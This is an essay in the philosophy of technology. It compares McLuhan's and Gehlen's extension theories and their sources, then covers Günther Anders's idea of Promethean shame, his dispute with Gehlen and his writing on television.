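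Pieper (2024), in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human?*, counts both Gehlen and McLuhan as extension theorists and argues that such theorists consider only a user and an artefact. A petrol engine adds to its owner's powers only while other people supply the fuel and do the repairs, and what extends one person's abilities may curtail another's. This criticism seems fair to Gehlen, who writes about human beings in general, but it is less fair to McLuhan, who asked "Who owns your extended eyes?" and warned people against leasing their senses to private companies.

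Other critics point to technologies that work inside the body. Guchet (2023) finds in *Technologies d'organes et extension theories* that extension theories leave out organ technologies altogether. The contraceptive pill raises a similar difficulty. *Proxemics and Prosthetics*, a study of McLuhan's sources, points out that people swallow the pill, so it does not extend an organ outwards. McLuhan treated it as a step backwards that turns people into nineteenth-century machines.

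Gehlen's organ replacement covers lamps and magnets, since by definition it includes what no human organ can do. (Brey uses "replacement" for something else, such as a car that makes legs unnecessary for travel, which Gehlen would call relief.) But Gehlen's account has much the same weakness as Brey's. Calling a tool a "replacement" is informative when there is an organ to compare it with, such as a tiger's claw or a bird's wing. No animal has an organ that does the work of an ionizer, so calling the ionizer a replacement only means that people cannot do this work with their bodies.

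### The sources McLuhan named

McLuhan's wording suggests a connection with Kapp. In McLuhan's 1962 piece, Narcissus falls in love with an "outering" of himself, which McLuhan explains in brackets as "projection, extension". Neuffer quotes an almost identical sentence and notes that McLuhan does not refer to Kapp. According to Pieper, scholars nevertheless generally trace the extension concept back to Kapp's book. Kapp wrote first, but that does not show that McLuhan had read him.

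"Outering" could be a literal translation of Hegel's *Entäußerung*, the process that Kapp adapted, but McLuhan seems to have reached the word through an English pun. *Proxemics and Prosthetics* quotes a later passage in which he calls all human artefacts "outerings or utterings" of the body or psyche, and so a kind of speech.

The sources McLuhan did name are enough to explain most of his theory. In *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), he quotes a passage from *The Silent Language*, in which the anthropologist Edward T. Hall says that people have developed extensions for practically everything they used to do with their bodies. Hall's examples begin with weapons, from teeth and fists to the atom bomb. Clothes and houses extend the body's control of its temperature, money stores labour, and transport networks do what feet and backs used to do. McLuhan's own examples of the skin, the road and the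 foot are all in the passage he quotes, which documents his debt to Hall.

*Proxemics and Prosthetics* also shows how McLuhan changed Hall's idea. Hall was describing activities that people carry on by other means, whereas McLuhan wrote about separate parts of the body and added that extending one sense disturbs the rest. To support this claim, he drew on the zoologist J. Z. Young, who had speculated that the brain acts to restore its rhythm after a disturbance. He then took the idea of autoamputation from Jonas and Selye.

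Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology and cities, could have passed Kapp's idea on to McLuhan, who cites Mumford's *The City in History* for the idea that a walled city extends the skin. But there seems to be no documented link from Kapp through Mumford to McLuhan, and the idea was available in English independently of both Kapp and Mumford. In *Laws of Media*, a late work, McLuhan quoted the American essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson as a precursor. Emerson had described the human body as the model for all tools in "Works and Days" (1870), seven years before Kapp's book appeared. Emerson, Kapp and McLuhan all cite Aristotle's remark that the hand is the tool of tools. Apart from this shared source, Kapp and McLuhan are connected, on present evidence, only by the similarity of their ideas.

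Gehlen and McLuhan both drew on Bergson. In his chapter on speech, McLuhan took from Bergson the idea that language lets the intellect detach itself from a wider reality. Bergson also wrote in *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932) that a workman's tool continues his arm, but it is unclear whether McLuhan knew the passage.

Gehlen and McLuhan seem not to have cited each other. Gehlen's book on technology had no English translation until the year McLuhan died. Gehlen could have read McLuhan in the last decade of his life, but he had published his three principles long before *Understanding Media* appeared.

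## Anders: shame before the machine, and his quarrel with Gehlen

Gehlen thought that tools make up for what people lack. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, Anders (1956) argued almost the reverse, that the better machines become, the more people feel that something is wrong with themselves. He called this Promethean shame and defined it as shame at the humiliatingly high quality of the things people have made.

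Anders (1902–1992), born Günther Stern, was the son of the psychologist William Stern and took his doctorate with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. He fled Germany for Paris in 1933, moved to the United States in 1936 and settled in Vienna in 1950. Christopher John Müller's English translation of his main work, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, came out in 2025.

### T. at the exhibition

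The essay on shame begins with diary entries from California in March 1942. Anders had gone round a technical exhibition with a companion he calls T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent. He also hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed to have brought such clumsy, outdated equipment among the machines.

Anders concluded that T. was ashamed of having come from the blind and very old-fashioned process of procreation and birth, when engineers had calculated the machines down to the last detail. The self-made man of the nineteenth century had been proud to owe everything to himself. Today's Prometheus, Anders says, has won so completely that he stands among his machines like a court dwarf, asks "Who am I, anyway?" and wishes he were a product too.

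Anders reads a lot into a man holding his hands behind his back, since many people walk round exhibitions that way. He replies to doubters that shame hides itself, because people become ashamed of being ashamed and cover it with indifference or brazenness. That describes embarrassed people well, but it makes his claim as hard to test as Kapp's claim of unconscious copying, because the man who hides his hands and the man who shows off both count as evidence.

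Anders better answers the objection that people should be proud of machines because "we" made them when he asks who "we" are. Ninety-nine per cent of people had no part in making a computer, he argues, and factory workers do such small parts of a job that they find no trace of their own ability in the result. Thies finds in Gehlen the similar argument that people have no reason to feel inferior to technology because it is their own creative achievement. Anders's reply also answers this, because an achievement of the species is little comfort to an individual faced with a machine.

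Other critics had long complained that modern life turns people into things. Anders thought T. had gone further, because T. was ashamed of *not* being a thing. Anders also gives the example of make-up, saying that women feel presentable only once their fingernails have the same dead polish as the appliances they handle. A reviewer in Public Discourse objects that wanting to look attractive need not mean turning oneself into an object for sale, which seems right.

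These examples rest on a general theory of shame. Zill (2015) explains in *Vom Verschwinden des Menschen* that Anders thought people are more ashamed of what they are than of what they have done. They find something in themselves that they did not choose and cannot shake off, and knowing that it is not their fault makes the shame worse. Birth fits this description. But shame also needs someone to be ashamed in front of, and a machine cannot judge anybody. Anders answers that T. despises himself as the machines would if they could. He has adopted their standards, or "deserted" to their camp.

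### A faulty construction

An American air force instructor told his cadets that the human being was, for their purposes, a "faulty construction". Anders takes the remark seriously, whether or not it was a joke, because only someone who measures people by machines could see a body as a construction. By that measure, things are adaptable and people are rigid, the reverse of the usual view. Engineers constantly rebuild their devices, but the rocket builder has much the same body as the cave dweller. An aircraft could fly higher if its pilot could stand it, and Anders writes that Icarus now falls because he himself fails, while the wax on his wings holds.

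"Human engineering" is the attempt to put this right. Researchers expose a body to cold, low pressure or a centrifuge to find the most it can bear. They train it until it can bear that level routinely, then raise the level slightly and start again. Anders compares this to the initiation rites that turn children into adults, except that here the machines count as the adults. He thinks it also reverses supply and demand, because the pilot now has to supply a body that meets the device's requirements, and whatever has become technically possible starts to look like a duty.

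Anders's grandest example of humiliation is General Douglas MacArthur. As Anders tells it, the American government let a computer, rather than MacArthur, decide on his plans for the Korean War, and the computer rejected them. MacArthur later headed a company that made office machines, and Anders reads this as revenge. In a note, Anders imagines how a novelist might continue the story. MacArthur would discover that running a company, like running a war, required computers, so he would have to consult the machines he wanted to punish.

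MacArthur did join Remington Rand, the maker of the UNIVAC computer, in 1952, but the rest of the story is doubtful. President Truman dismissed him in 1951 for publicly opposing government policy, and there seems to be no good evidence that a computer settled the matter. Even as Anders tells it, the story is more about wounded pride than shame, because MacArthur wants revenge and so has not accepted that the machine is better.

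### The Promethean gap

Promethean shame is part of a larger problem that Anders calls the Promethean gap. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, lists its four forms: between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and the manufactured device and the human body. Shame comes from the last. The other three matter more for Anders's main worry, the hydrogen bomb. He writes that people can bomb hundreds of thousands but "cannot sufficiently mourn them or feel remorse" (Müller's translation).

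So people become obsolete in more than one sense. Their bodies are out of date, and their imagination and feelings lag behind what they make. An essay on Anders in Political Theology adds that "obsolete" normally describes a thing that has stopped serving human purposes, so calling humans obsolete means imagining a world in which the people who built it are no longer useful. Anders also feared the literal end of humanity, since people could now kill everyone.

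Anders's remedy was to train the moral imagination until people could grasp what their products do. Public Discourse finds this too vague without an account of human nature to say which changes are improvements. The objection is serious, because Anders complains of dehumanisation while denying that humans have a fixed nature. Zill sees the same puzzle in Anders's writing on the history of feelings, and suggests that one can show a loss only from within, by comparison with what went before. The objection hardly matters for the bomb, because nobody needs a theory of human nature to think that people who build one should be able to picture what it does. It matters more for the pilot in the centrifuge, because he may be happy with his training.

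### Animals or products as the measure

In a 1929 lecture, Anders described the human as an indefinite creature with no fixed nature. Political Theology retells a myth he wrote, in which the gods make humans last and leave them kneaded but unbaked. Like Gehlen's deficient being, such a creature has to make a world for itself. Gehlen's humans change their surroundings to survive, but the young Anders thought that humans resented a world that could do without them and wanted to "take revenge" on it.

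By 1956 Anders thought it was no longer enough to compare people with animals. People now lived among products, so he compared them with products. For Gehlen, each invention makes up for some human defect, as the aeroplane replaces the wings that people never had. For Anders, each new machine can add a defect, because it does something else that people cannot. The air force instructor sees a pilot whose body cannot keep up with the aeroplane.

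The two comparisons are compatible, since a pilot can lack both wings and resistance to acceleration, but they support different kinds of claim. Gehlen says that humans are badly equipped. Anders describes how the body looks to people who have adopted the standards of machines, which he thinks is a mistake. The biologists' objections to Gehlen therefore don't apply to Anders, because he doesn't have to claim that the human body is a poor one. His account is weaker in explaining why people feel ashamed, since machines outdo them at single tasks and they have to care about a task before being outdone at it bothers them. Few dockers, for example, are likely to have envied cranes for lifting more than they could.

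Gehlen's own theory partly supports Anders's conclusion. If technology replaces first organic materials, then muscle power and then the control of action, nothing in that sequence exempts the human body, which is organic too. Gehlen's explanation is that people understand dead matter better than living things, which would also lead an engineer with an unreliable pilot to build an autopilot rather than try to improve the pilot. Anders noticed this when he wrote about the instruments that people send up in rockets because they cannot go themselves. He later studied the first astronauts, former military pilots who had expected to fly. According to Zill, they were passengers in capsules that ran automatically or were controlled from the ground, and they protested mostly in vain.

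Gehlen does not conclude that people are obsolete, because he thinks they still set the purposes of technology. Anders disputes even this role by claiming that whatever is possible becomes a duty. Anyone who accepts both Gehlen's trend and Anders's claim will find it hard to say what people are still for. But Anders's claim is too strong as a general rule, because governments and companies have dropped many machines that engineers thought they could build, such as the nuclear-powered bomber that the United States gave up in 1961.

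### Fascination or shame

Thies presents Anders and Gehlen as opponents on people's basic response to machines, which is shame for Anders and fascination for Gehlen. Gehlen thinks a machine fascinates people because its rhythm resembles their own pulse and step. For Anders, people are ashamed because they have nothing like the machine's precision.

Anders's text contains much of what Gehlen describes. It opens with a poem whose speaker longs to be one of the machines, to run on a fixed track and do tomorrow what he did yesterday. This longing is very close to Gehlen's idea of a fascination with automatism. In a note on factory work, Anders says that people who work at a machine soon stop experiencing the repetitions as a series, just as nobody counts their own breaths. Gehlen thought routine frees the mind, but Anders suspects that the worker's self is fading away.

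Fascination is probably more basic than shame. Small children love diggers and trains long before they have any skill that a machine could outdo. Shame comes later and to fewer people, when a machine does well what they had been proud of doing themselves. Anders imagines a man in front of his first computer whispering, "My God, what that thing can do!" The man seems to feel both fascination and shame.

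### The hand axe and the hydrogen bomb

Gehlen held that technology is morally neutral. At the start of his book, in a sentence Thies quotes, he says that even the crudest flint hand axe was both a useful tool and a deadly weapon, and so had the same ambiguity as atomic energy today. He calls the world of technology a "great human being", as ingenious and as destructive as its makers. He also thought that lasting peace would require advanced technology, since states could not otherwise check each other's weapons.

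Anders's counterexample is the hydrogen bomb, which he thought nobody could use for a good purpose. Taken literally, this may be wrong, since American engineers planned to dig harbours with nuclear explosions and Soviet engineers put out burning gas wells with them. But such uses are marginal, and a weapon that can kill a million people at once is hardly ambiguous in the way a hand axe is.

Anders also makes a broader argument that covers ordinary devices. People live in a system of devices that has already settled a great deal before they choose an end and look for a means to it. He compares television viewers, who can pick a programme, to condemned prisoners who may decide whether they want the beans in their last meal sweet or sour. Refusing to buy a set does not help, because everyone else's world has already changed. He exaggerates when he says that giving up one such device means giving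 up all the others and so one's life, but someone without a car in a city built for cars still has to live with the effects of cars.

Gehlen partly accepts this argument. He thinks single tools are neutral, but says industry, technology and natural science now depend on one another so closely that it makes no sense to ask which comes first. Thies calls the result a superstructure that has become independent of what individuals intend. Gehlen thinks people can no longer survive without this superstructure, whereas Anders fears it will destroy them.

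### What is a horse?

Anders eventually rejected Gehlen's field. In an essay dated 1979, which Zill discusses, he calls the question "What is the human being?" philosophically infantile. He thinks it assumes that humans have a special mission, and therefore a creator who sent them on it. He says that nobody asks what the horse is, and that Scheler would never have written a book about the horse's place in the cosmos. Elsewhere he remarks that philosophers who define humans by what philosophers do are as comical as washerwomen who define humans as the washing animal.

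Zoologists do ask what a horse is, and Gehlen's question is closer to theirs than Anders allows. Anders's point about a creator applies better to Scheler than to Gehlen, who had refused to explain humans by spirit. The objection about the washerwomen is harder to dismiss, because Gehlen also makes a claim about everyone at once when he calls humans acting beings. Anders had a political reason to distrust such claims, since telling unemployed people that humans are makers by nature does not help them.

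The essay appeared in the second volume of *Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1980), whose preface describes the book as a philosophical anthropology for the age of technocracy. Zill resolves the apparent contradiction by calling Anders's anthropology negative. Its only claim is that humans have no essence, and a theory of what technology does to them covers the rest.

### Priority, and the year 1933

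Anders claimed that he had described the unfixed human before Gehlen, and the dates support his claim. After his 1929 lecture he published the idea in two French essays, in 1934 and 1936, while Gehlen's *Der Mensch* appeared in 1940. But the idea is older than both men. Zill finds its core in the myth in Plato's *Protagoras*, and in 1886 Nietzsche called the human the animal that is "not yet fixed", a phrase Gehlen quotes. Both men also learned from Scheler, who had taught Anders. These shared sources are enough to explain the likeness, and there seems to be no evidence that Gehlen read the French essays.

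Anders had other reasons to dislike Gehlen. Gehlen joined the Nazi party in 1933, the year Anders fled. He also signed the professors' declaration of support for Hitler and stood in at Frankfurt for the theologian Paul Tillich, whom the new government had suspended. He became a professor at Leipzig the following year. The first edition of *Der Mensch* ended with a chapter on "supreme systems of leadership", which he replaced after the war. Anders dedicated his 1956 book to his father, who had lost his chair in Hamburg in 1933 and died in exile.

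After his return to Europe, Anders refused any contact with Gehlen. In a letter of August 1963, he accused the philosopher Theodor W. Adorno of having made a truce with a man who, as an adult, had loudly gone along with Nazism. This hostility explains the tone of the priority claim, but it does not show whether Gehlen borrowed anything.

The title of Gehlen's 1957 book, "The Soul in the Technical Age", resembles Anders's 1956 subtitle, "On the Soul in the Age of the Second Industrial Revolution". The 1949 version of Gehlen's book had no "soul" in its title, so he or his publisher may have had Anders in mind. Gehlen is unlikely to have taken more than this from Anders, because his three principles are older than Anders's book, and he cites Freyer, Bergson and Schmidt, but not Anders, in his footnotes on organ replacement and the fascination with automatism.

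### Kapp, McLuhan and television

Anders seems not to have mentioned Kapp. He could have heard of Kapp from Cassirer, whom he counted among his first teachers, but he studied with Cassirer before Cassirer published his pages on Kapp in 1925. Kapp thought that toolmakers recognise themselves in what they have made, while Anders thought that workers find nothing of themselves in the finished product.

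Anders has more in common with McLuhan, because both wrote at length about television. Angerer (2026), in *Delivered World*, says that Anders proposed a "co-substantiality" of people, technology and media almost ten years before McLuhan, though their books are eight years apart. The word is also a little misleading, because in the essay on shame people dream of being co-substantial with machines but cannot be, whereas McLuhan thought that media really are parts of ourselves.

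Anders was early to write about television, however. Radio and television, he wrote, "bring the mountain to the prophet and the world to the human". Viewers see an event as it happens but cannot answer or take part, so he called the event a phantom, neither quite present nor quite absent. Once the broadcast matters more than the event, organisers arrange the event to suit the broadcast. Angerer points to a 1953 study that gives this some support, in which Kurt and Gladys Lang compared the television coverage of a parade for MacArthur in Chicago with what people saw on the street. Nearly all the disappointed spectators said they should have stayed at home and watched it on television.

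Anders and McLuhan agree that a medium changes people whatever its content, but they describe the change in opposite directions. McLuhan argues that media extend the senses out into the world and that this extension numbs people. In Anders's account, television brings the world into the home, and viewers lose the chance to reply.

Angerer shows no direct link between McLuhan and Anders. McLuhan could have read Anders in English, because the magazine *Dissent* printed a version of the television essay in 1956 and the anthology *Mass Culture*, which also included work by McLuhan, reprinted it a year later. He quite possibly knew the essay, but this does not show that he took anything from it. They were also writing about the same thing, since Anders drew on American television. By the mid-1950s half of all households in the United States had a television, while only 4 per cent of West Germans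 had access to one.
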